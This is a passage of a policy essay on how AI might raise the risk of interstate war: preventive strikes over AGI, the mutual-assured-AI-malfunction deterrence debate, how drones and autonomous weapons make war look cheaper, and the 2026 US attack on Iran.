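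Even when the shift is sudden, there is a deal that would leave both states better off than war. If the rising state handed over slightly more than half the income every year, the declining state would get a little more than the 5 that war offers it. The rising state would keep almost 5, while its 40 per cent chance of victory is worth only 4 before subtracting the cost of fighting. But after the declining state's chance of victory fell by 30 points, it could gain only 2 by fighting, so the rising state could cut the declining state's share to a fifth. The declining state knows in advance that the rising state would gain about 3 by breaking its promise.

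Moderate increases in the cost of war, c, deter attack less than one might expect. Raising c from 1 to 4 moves the turning point only from about 6 points to about 9, because a state with a higher cost of war can also threaten less next year and so has less to gain from waiting. Once c exceeds 5, attacking is worth less than this year's income alone, and no shift in power makes it worthwhile. The prospect of nuclear retaliation, which Fearon expects to survive AGI, would put c far above 5.

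Doubts about success also lower the value of attacking now, by 1 for each drop of ten percentage points in the chance of winning, the same as an extra unit of cost. If war costs 1 and the declining state has only a 20 per cent chance of winning today, it has no reason to attack, however fast its rival is rising.

A state worried about AI could raid its rival's data centres to try to prevent the shift, rather than fight for the whole prize. In the first case in the table, a successful raid would leave the declining state with a future worth 5 from next year instead of 2, a gain of 2.7 at today's value. If the raid has an even chance of success, it is worthwhile only if the losses from retaliation and everything else total less than 1.35. If those losses are just 0.1, perhaps because nobody can prove who carried out the raid, a 4 per cent chance of success is enough.

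### What leaders would have to expect from AI

In a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and find the probability low in absolute terms. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables they use in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*. Leaders consider what kind of shift in power is coming, how well the various forms of preventive action would work, what the downsides of each would be, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable.

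The first three correspond roughly to d, the chance of success and c. The example assumes the fourth, since its rising state always takes whatever it can. Real states differ in whether they would do so. Canada would also fall behind if the United States built AGI, but nobody expects it to bomb American data centres.

The incentive to attack depends largely on how quickly AI spreads through economies and armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a country that is behind has time to catch up, and it loses ground in small steps like those that kept the peace in the example. If AI systems could rapidly improve themselves and change the military balance within months, the country would lose ground all at once. Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military power and a lasting benefit from being first.

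An earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war is more likely to begin as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One likely reason is that a state that already has AGI has seen what it can do and may have new ways to attack cheaply, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The final version applies the same comparison to preventive attacks, a wider category than war. A covert attack on a computer network could count as one even if no war followed.

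American analysts have discussed using force to stay ahead. Jacob Stokes, a China specialist at CNAS, wrote in 2026 that China might surprise the United States by reaching AGI first, or coming close. In that case, he argued, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China had finished it. Chinese officials may reasonably take such proposals as evidence about American intentions, even though the proposals are not government policy.

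Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate an AI programme. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. But they think a government might risk war if a rival's best systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, since both sides would care more about the island's chips.

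China may have less reason to attack than its position in the race suggests. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets American companies build AGI first, learns from them and then uses the technology better. Bombing those companies would destroy what China hoped to copy. Michael Mazarr of RAND observes that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and consider adoption as important as having the best model. If they are right, reaching AGI second would affect the balance of power much less than being slow to use it.

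### Belief and fact

Mueller stresses that until AGI exists, leaders can act only on their beliefs about it. He lists four powers that enthusiasts attribute to AGI: irresistible military and cyber attack, near-perfect defence, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system. A government that believed a rival was about to acquire all four would have a strong motive to attack.

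Leaders may attack even if they think a large loss of power is unlikely. Suppose the leaders of the declining state think there is a one-in-five chance of the 30-point fall, and otherwise expect no change. If war costs 1, attacking is worth 5 and waiting is worth 4.96, so they attack. If war costs 4, they attack only if they think the fall is at least about 44 per cent likely. The costs of war therefore deter leaders more when they are unsure of the threat, as they probably would be with AGI.

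Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for it. He admits that the US government can do little to prevent such exaggeration, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large promises to investors. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma. Officials need to know how powerful AI may become, but those who take the warnings most seriously may also be the most ready to attack.

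Chinese intelligence would probably follow American AI progress closely because American developers are unlikely to have good enough security to prevent it, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from IAPS, an AI policy think tank in Washington. The paper also says that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism would lower the risk of an attack for now, but it could also mean that Chinese leaders change their minds late and all at once, when the shift in power they fear is close.

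### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some writers think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

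Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state racing to build superintelligence first gives its rivals reason to sabotage the project. If the state loses control of the system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. The rivals could start by secretly spoiling a model's training and, if that failed, physically attack data centres. A state that foresees this will not try to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe sabotage is easy enough that this already describes the present situation. To keep it stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

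Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that this would work. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state might also expect to reach superintelligence before anyone struck, and then use it to block the attack. Mazarr repeats these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

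The objection about targets is strong against a bombing campaign but weaker against sabotage. The largest training run may depend on a few sites, and a saboteur can corrupt its software or data without destroying hundreds of buildings. However, a company can restart a spoiled training run, so sabotage mild enough to avoid a war may only delay the project. An attack that ended the project would be very hard to distinguish from an act of war. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf point to the same difficulty, since most customers moved their work elsewhere.

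The missing threshold is a more serious problem. A state that attacks early may start a war over a system that would never have threatened it, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first.

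*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) uses game theory to model the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China, as strategists did with nuclear weapons early in the nuclear age. If such a model showed that each side would do best to sabotage the other, it would support the claim that sabotage is tempting. It would give less support to deterrence, which is supposed to make carrying out the threat of sabotage unnecessary. The result would also depend on the values the model's designer assigned to winning, losing and being attacked.

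Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence is also a case for expecting war. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has every reason to fight before it loses the race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. That makes checking on the rival much more valuable than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

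### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the alternatives by which part of an attacker's calculation they change. A government can make an attack less likely to succeed, make it more damaging to the attacker, or make peace more attractive.

Protection includes air defences, concealment, harder targets, spare capacity and not depending on a single critical site. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed and hardened data centres, particularly if AGI requires enormous amounts of compute. But a country has to spend money and accept slower research in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller also warns that lowering the odds of success does little against attackers who lose almost nothing by trying, as in the raid with a 4 per cent chance of success.

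Mueller also lists striking first to destroy the weapons a rival would use as a form of protection. He notes that such a strike could itself start a major war.

Threats of retaliation are cheaper, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. Both could credibly threaten to answer a large missile attack. A subtle attack would be harder to deter, since the victim may not know who was responsible, or even that an attack took place. Threatening to do equal damage to the attacker's AI may not deter an attack either. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own programme to wreck the leader's.

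The third approach is to reassure the rival or offer it something. The United States and China could share some technology, let their companies work together or make their intentions easier to check. Mueller considers this ambitious while the two governments are so hostile to each other, but he notes that people who predict enormous change from AI often assume the hostility will last forever. Both countries will have new leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before anyone has AGI.

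Some of these measures conflict. A country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Forces that can retaliate can usually attack as well. Mueller finds fewer objections to resilience, which threatens nobody, and to better methods of tracing covert attacks.

Two later RAND proposals also rely mainly on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States prepare to survive whatever course AGI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr wants both countries to watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. His plan depends most on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would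 justify a desperate attack.

### Whether delay or speed is the danger

Sarah Kreps fears a long and uncertain wait for AGI, unlike Miles Brundage, who fears a hurried race. She compares the wait to the early nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She expects the uncertainty to be worse with AI.

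Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can observe some signs of progress, such as published test results and the amount of compute a developer uses. Under those conditions, a quicker arrival would shorten the dangerous period. AGI could then help prevent crises, for example by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade. Countries could build their own forecasting systems but agree on how to test them. Kreps accepts that a government that reveals its progress may suffer if its rival keeps quiet, so she proposes that both disclose information in small steps that the other can check.

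Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He fears that a state will attack because it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent or acquire an unstoppable cyberweapon. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop the ideas, hotlines and agreements that helped them avoid nuclear war, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

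He finds evidence that AI companies are rushing. Outside testers now often get a few days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier developers sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is good evidence that competition affects safety, but less direct evidence about war, which depends on decisions by governments rather than companies.

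The bargaining example supports part of Brundage's argument, that speed matters, because a loss of 30 points is peaceful over six years but leads to war if it comes at once. It also supports part of Kreps's, that leaders who cannot see the shift may greatly overestimate it. But openness would not help if the rival really were approaching a decisive advantage, because a government that could see this would be more certain that it had to act soon.

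Kreps's case also depends on AGI being a long way off. Rendall and colleagues note that forecasts for AGI have shortened quickly and that many experts now expect it within a decade. If AGI will arrive soon whatever governments do, accelerating saves little time and Brundage's concern becomes the more pressing one.

The two writers agree on at least one practical measure, tracking compute. Brundage thinks large chip clusters are visible enough to be the basis of an inspection system like the one for nuclear material. He acknowledges that this has limits, since a country can rent chips abroad, the same chips can serve civilian or military purposes, and better algorithms can get more from fewer chips.

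### Promises a stronger state might keep

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is the commitment problem as the rising state faces it. They see two kinds of solution. The United States could ensure that breaking its promise would harm its own interests, or it could make itself unable to break the promise.

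A public pledge is the simplest example of the first kind, because a government that breaks it loses some of its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this loss is enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. And a government that had gained overwhelming power might no longer care what others thought. In the bargaining example, the rising state gains about 3 by breaking its promise, so a penalty worth 1 would not reassure its rival.

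They also point out that intentions change. A rival may trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what great power would do to anyone who held it. A sacrifice that a state makes to show its intentions reveals much more about the people now in office than about those who will decide later. Fearon's original model avoids this difficulty by treating each state as a single actor with fixed aims.

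Making a promise physically hard to break would deal with both problems. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees, and most depend on technology that does not exist yet. The more speculative ideas they consider include placing something in escrow, building defences that would protect other countries, and designing systems whose abilities degrade automatically. Steps the government could take sooner include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide an AI model's behaviour, and changing who inside the government may use the most powerful systems.

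Reassuring rivals is easier if they are uncertain. China may doubt that AI can bring decisive power, that the United States will gain that power first, or that the United States would use it to destroy China. It may also expect to catch up later. Each doubt lowers the expected loss from waiting, so a promise that is only partly convincing could be enough to prevent an attack. This seems the most useful part of the argument, because it does not require China to trust the United States completely. It also suggests that boasting about American dominance in AI is counterproductive, since it removes the doubts that make reassurance possible.

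India and Pakistan set a modest precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, and the agreement has lasted through a war and several crises. But both states could retaliate throughout that time, and a promise about AI would have to last after one side had become much stronger.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

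Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons since 1945. A rival was developing a technology that could change the balance of power, and its facilities were vulnerable for a few years at most. The table lists the main cases in which a state attacked such a programme outside an existing war, or considered doing so.

| Programme | Possible attacker | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1940s | United States | American leaders rejected preventive war, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
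| China, 1963–64 | United States | Officials studied air strikes and sabotage but rejected them, and China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | India considered bombing the enrichment plant at Kahuta but did not |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | The Pentagon planned a strike, but the government negotiated a freeze |
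| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor, and Syria did not retaliate |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Both bombed nuclear sites during a 12-day war |

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that fear of a rival's rise can lead people to consider extreme measures. They cite the plans against China and a proposal by Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not attack in either case.

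The potential attackers held back when they expected severe retaliation. In the 1940s the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and India worried that Pakistan would bomb its nuclear plants in return. In 1964 American officials also doubted that strikes would do more than delay China, and some thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance much. In the example's terms, these beliefs amount to a high c, doubtful success and a modest d.

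Iraq and Syria were easier targets because each country's nuclear programme depended heavily on one reactor and neither could do Israel much harm in return. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. The bombing of Iran in 2025 did not settle whether such attacks work either, since a much larger war began eight months later. A preventive attack may therefore delay a rival's programme but also lead the rival to hide its work better and give it more reason to finish.

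A US–Chinese conflict over AI would resemble the cases in which leaders decided against attacking more than those in which they attacked. Both countries have nuclear weapons and many data centres, and both could copy a model to another site. The risk of attack is greater for a country without nuclear weapons whose AI programme depends on a few large buildings. Covert attacks may also be more likely than open ones. The Stuxnet worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, had damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by 2010 and delayed Iran's nuclear programme without leading to war. A state that feared a rival's AI would probably try something similar long before it considered a missile strike.

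### How often fear leads to attack

Research on nuclear programmes suggests that feeling threatened matters. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies were far apart, and if the state building the weapons was highly autocratic. The first two conditions describe China and the United States fairly well, since their armies fought in Korea. But the study counts plans along with attacks, so it explains why leaders consider attacking better than why they go ahead.

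In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland gives fear a larger role, arguing that the greatest wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a steep decline. He interprets Germany's decision in 1914 as an attempt to fight before Russia grew too strong. If he is right, the rarity of preventive war is not very reassuring, because the few cases include some of the worst wars in history.

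Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, finds that fear leads to pre-emption less often than anger or overconfidence. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner suggest a reason in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001). In their experiments, fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safer options, while angry people were more optimistic and took more risks. Pre-emptive wars are also rare. Dan Reiter found in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) that only three wars between states since 1816 had begun because the attacker thought the enemy was about to strike.

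These findings concern imminent attack, whereas a leader worried about AGI would have months or years to think. The word "fear" also has two meanings here. Copeland's leaders calculate that their country will be weaker later, which they could do calmly, while Schneider and the psychologists study an emotion that makes people cautious. A government could expect its country to grow weaker and still hold back from attacking because it was frightened.

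In Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and companies in an AI race, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from releasing a radically powerful system. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that this concern has grown over time. The players' choices show that people think of attacking without much prompting once they believe the race has a winner, but not how often real leaders would attack, because players do not risk their own cities.

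Overconfidence may be more important to watch for. In the bargaining example, a state with a true 20 per cent chance of winning has no reason to attack, whatever it fears from its rival, but if its generals tell it the chance is 60 per cent, the same fear is enough to make it start a war.

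## Wars that look cheaper to start

A government that correctly judges its chances of winning may still be tempted to attack because it expects to lose little. This is RAND's third pathway, in which machines take over work that soldiers used to do, fewer soldiers die, voters object less, and leaders use force in disputes they would once have left alone.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons could do harm overall even if they save lives in each war. If they cut the deaths in an average war by a third but wars became twice as common, total deaths would rise by a third. Better weapons would make this worse, because they let a government risk fewer of its own people. The paper therefore recommends requiring armies to keep a substantial number of humans on the battlefield, so that going to war still puts a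 government's own soldiers at risk.

### How a lower cost can lead to war

As long as war brings some losses, some peaceful settlement is better for both sides, so low losses do not cause war by themselves. They can cause war when one state does not know how much the other would suffer.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost B either 0.05 or 0.25. If A knows which, it can demand the most B will concede, 0.55 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, and B accepts. A prefers this to war even if fighting would cost it nothing, because war would bring it only 0.5 on average.

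Now suppose A considers the two costs equally likely. B knows its own cost, but it would claim to have the lower one either way. A can demand 0.55, which B always accepts. Or it can demand 0.75, which B accepts half the time. The other half of the time they fight, and A gets 0.5 minus its own cost, a. On average, the larger demand brings A

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (0.5 − a) = 0.625 − 0.5a.

This is more than 0.55 only if a is below 0.15.

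| A's cost of war | Value of demanding 0.55 | Average value of demanding 0.75 | A's choice | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.525 | Demand 0.55 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | Demand 0.75 | One in two |

The balance of power is the same in both rows, but A is willing to risk war in the second because war would cost it less. Mistakenly believing that war would cost less has the same effect. If war would cost A 0.2 but its leaders expect 0.05, they make the larger demand and get 0.525 on average, less than they could have had without any risk.

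If B buys the same machines and every cost drops to a quarter of its old level, A doesn't gamble. A's cost is again 0.05, but B's is now either 0.0125 or 0.0625. A can safely demand 0.5125, while the risky demand of 0.5625 is worth only about 0.506 on average. In this example, cheaper weapons are therefore most dangerous while only one side has them. But if the two sides also disagree about who would win, lower costs can prevent a settlement even when both benefit equally.

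RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. The dissertation advises the United States to concentrate on weapons that help it win and mobilise cheaply, rather than on making fighting cheaper. That would make its commitment to the third country more believable and help deter an attack.

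### Drones and support for using force

Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones, which keep pilots safe but leave the decisions to humans. Drones are a reasonable proxy for AI weapons here because this pathway depends on how many of its own people a government has to risk.

For years, critics relied on anecdotes to argue that drones would make leaders too willing to fight. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, used survey experiments and found that Americans were more willing to support drone missions than missions that put US forces in danger. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, put a similar question to 78 American officers. Each read about a plan to destroy a foreign chemical weapons plant with drones, a crewed bomber or ground troops. The plans were otherwise identical, with a moderate chance of success and a 50 per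 cent chance that the enemy would attack the US forces involved. Lin-Greenberg also asked 1,609 American adults whether they approved of such a mission, telling some that it would probably succeed and others that it would probably fail.

| Force used | Officers who would launch the mission | Public approval if success is likely | Public approval if success is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 63% | 77% | 40% |
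| Crewed aircraft | 31% | 61% | 20% |
| Ground troops | 8% | 53% | 16% |

The officers' answers support RAND's pathway more strongly than the public's do, because many officers who would have launched the mission with drones would evidently have called it off without them. For the public, success mattered more than the type of force. Using drones instead of ground troops raised approval by about 24 percentage points, but a good chance of success raised it by 37 points or more. People preferred a ground raid that would probably work to a drone strike that would probably fail. In an earlier survey of 303 adults, Lin-Greenberg found no significant difference between the three types of force.

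Foreign civilian deaths may affect public support for war even more than military casualties do. Walsh had earlier compared a successful drone strike that harmed no civilians with three alternatives: a raid that would cause about 25 US military casualties, a strike that would probably fail, and a strike that would kill civilians. According to Lawfare, the results implied that support depended most on civilian deaths. If so, more accurate weapons could make war more acceptable to voters even if they saved no soldiers.

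These findings may not apply to other countries. The RAND dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. Russians may not answer questions about war frankly, but the result is a reason not to assume that robots give an authoritarian government as much political freedom to go to war as they give an elected one.

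UNIDIR (2023) found that states have mostly used armed drones for surveillance and for targeted strikes in places where nobody could easily shoot them down. The United States carried out about 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, in areas where it was unwilling to send an army. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* concludes that drones make some states, especially democracies, more likely to attack suspected militants. This is good evidence that governments use more force when they risk less by doing so, but these drone campaigns did not become wars between states.

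An article in War on the Rocks predicted that the drones of its day would have little effect on relations between states, because air defences could shoot them down. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues the opposite, citing the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, where armed drones had a dominant and perhaps decisive role. But Libya and Syria were civil wars that drew in other states, and a weapon can decide battles without having influenced the decision to fight. Nagorno-Karabakh is the best of these examples, although even there Azerbaijan lost many lives in winning.

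### What happens when a drone is shot down

Drones may also make a crisis less likely to escalate, because the side that loses one has no deaths to avenge. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested this in games held at Harvard and MIT Lincoln Labs in autumn 2017. The 28 players had military experience and formed seven teams, each playing a US air operations planning cell.

The scenario involved two invented countries, Dakastan, an American ally, and its hostile neighbour Katunia. The teams first had to decide whether to send a Predator drone, a crewed MC-12 with similar sensors, or both on a reconnaissance flight along the disputed border. Six teams sent only the drone. The seventh sent both, partly because it thought Katunia was less likely to shoot at a crewed aircraft. This shows a strong preference for drones, but not that the teams would have cancelled the flight without one,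 because the game did not offer that choice.

In another scenario, a Katunian missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and teams had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and three that they had lost an MC-12 with its crew of four. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew planned strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

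Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only seven games. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to strike anyway, the probability that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. In a survey, 158 officers likewise chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, expects states to send drones into disputed airspace more often because doing so risks less. He found in a separate game that a rival may also shoot at drones more readily. The overall risk of war depends on how often such incidents happen and how likely each one is to escalate. If drones made incidents three times as common but each was only a fifth as likely to lead to war, the risk would fall by 40 per cent. The wargames did not measure either number, and the players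 were American military personnel, not the politicians who would make the final decision.

His findings are also less reassuring about a planned attack than about a border incident. In the games, the side that showed restraint had lost only a machine. A country attacked by robots would still lose people, and the fact that the attacker had risked none of its own would give it no reason to respond mildly.

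Two real incidents resemble the games. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and one of its crew died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk surveillance drone worth $130 million. Trump approved strikes in return, then called them off. He said killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States launched a cyberattack instead. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a nearby American patrol plane with about 35 people on board. If that is true, Iran also saw the drone as a safer target.

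According to The World (2022), a broader war was avoided because the aircraft was a drone. Chatham House's *Trump, the polls, and the war with Iran* (2026) offers another explanation, that the commentator Tucker Carlson had apparently convinced Trump that a war would cost him re-election. Both may be right, because voters might have demanded revenge if a crew had died. The following winter, a rocket attack that Washington blamed on an Iranian-backed militia killed an American contractor in Iraq. Trump ordered airstrikes on the militia, and days later, after its supporters had attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, he had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed.

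### Whether machines make war cheap

Burdette and his co-authors doubt, in their *Bulletin* article, that AI will reduce losses in a major war as much as people expect. They note that drones in Ukraine have added to soldiers, not replaced them. Each side has used enormous numbers of drones and still suffered hundreds of thousands of military casualties, because infantry must hold the ground. The war offers little encouragement to a leader who hopes to conquer territory without losing soldiers, though it might offer more to one who only wants to punish a neighbour from the air.

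Large robotic forces are also expensive. Lin-Greenberg puts the price of a Predator at just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for an MC-12. But a thousand Predators would still cost more than $4 billion, not counting operators, bases and satellite links. Competition may also use up any savings. In their study of future warfare, Burdette and his colleagues expect AI to favour the side with more aircraft, which gives each side a reason to spend its savings on buying more.

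Replaceable machines may also lengthen wars, since a government that loses mostly equipment can keep fighting as long as its factories can replace the losses. If robots halved the monthly cost of a war but it lasted three times as long, the total cost would rise by half. In Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that this endurance also gives a state bargaining power, because armed drones make its threat to "stay the course" more believable, particularly against a state without them. A rival that believes the threat may concede without a fight.

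These objections concern the actual losses and expense of a war. Those would restrain a government that planned for a long war, but not one that expected to win before they accumulated.

### Expected costs and the attack on Iran

When the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, President Trump was confident that the campaign would be quick and decisive, according to *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a *New York Times* account reprinted in the Irish Times. Iran had responded weakly when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January 2026 American commandos had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. *Five Takeaways From WSJ's Reporting on Trump's Decision to Launch a War* (Bergengruen, Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 strikes convinced Trump he could bomb Iran, absorb a brief backlash and then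 decide how the fighting ended.

The Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, encouraged these hopes at the White House on 11 February. His team predicted that a joint campaign could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks. It also said the regime would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz and would probably do little damage to American interests nearby. The next day, US intelligence officials agreed that American forces could kill Iran's leader and cripple its military, but they dismissed the Israeli plan for a popular uprising and a new government.

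Trump also heard repeated warnings about the risks. General Dan Caine, his top military adviser, told him that a major campaign would severely deplete American weapons stocks, especially missile interceptors, and that Iran might block the strait. Intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard warned that killing Iran's supreme leader could bring a harder-line government to power, according to Ynetnews' *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Trump expected Iran to give in before it could close the strait. When he announced the attack, he acknowledged that American lives might be lost, Fortune (2026) reported. He said the war would be over within six weeks, but nearly six months later it was still going on. By then, 18 American service members had died in combat-related operations and the Pentagon had counted another 756 wounded.

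Much of this comes from anonymous officials, who had reason to show they had foreseen the trouble. But the accounts agree on the main point, and Just Security also concludes that warnings had to compete with "a theory of quick success".

Trump's behaviour in January gives some support to the inference that he would have held back if he had expected a longer war with heavier losses. He threatened to strike Iran but held off, partly because ships and troops had moved to the Caribbean, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Nightly's *All the President's men* adds that American bases in the Middle East were short of air defences against the expected retaliation. The attack came after the United States had moved more forces there. But Israel had also not been ready in January, and other governments had urged restraint, so fear of heavy losses was only one possible reason for the delay.

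Trump had several motives that did not depend on the war being easy. He wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and to destroy its missiles, and Iran had plotted to kill him. Netanyahu argued for preventive war on the grounds that waiting would make an attack harder, because Iran would use the time to speed up its missile production and protect its nuclear programme. The expectation of an easy war probably did more to make Trump impatient with the alternatives. His negotiators thought they could reach some agreement, but only after months of talks, and his secretary of state preferred to continue the economic pressure.

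The bargaining example fits some of these events. The United States made a large demand: that Iran stop enriching uranium in exchange for free nuclear fuel. Iran refused. Trump thought Iran would find a war unbearable, but its leaders were willing to endure a great deal. His advisers had warned him that this might happen, so he seems to have discounted the information more than lacked it.

Public opinion fits the pathway less well. Although the campaign risked relatively few American lives, Chatham House reports that only 27 per cent of Americans approved of the strikes, far below the 61 per cent who approved of a promising mission by crewed aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's survey. Trump had less reason to fear voters than in 2019, but that was because the constitution barred him from running again, not because of technology.

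The evidence that AI made the war look less risky is weaker still. Neither newspaper's account of the deliberations lists AI among Trump's reasons. The technology that features most clearly is the guided bomb. Caine would warn of a difficulty in part of the operation, then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. Trump appeared to think the second point cancelled out the first. The earlier operations that impressed him still put people at risk instead of relying on machines alone, since pilots bombed the nuclear sites and commandos captured Maduro. AI may have improved the military's forecasts or helped those operations succeed, but no public evidence shows that either affected his decision.

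AI may have influenced Trump's view of the war more after it began than before. He used the number of Iranian targets destroyed as a key measure of success, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima. Targeting software helped raise that number, so it may have given him a reason to continue the war even if it had no part in his decision to start it.

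## Economic upheaval and wars of distraction

In the fourth pathway that RAND describes, AI might lead to war by causing economic and social upheaval. Leaders who lose support as a result might try to win it back through aggression abroad. Political scientists call this a diversionary war.

A leader would choose such a war only if they expected people to rally behind the government in a crisis. There would also have to be an enemy that the public already distrusts and that the country has some chance of beating. And war would have to look more promising than suppressing the unrest or dealing with its causes.

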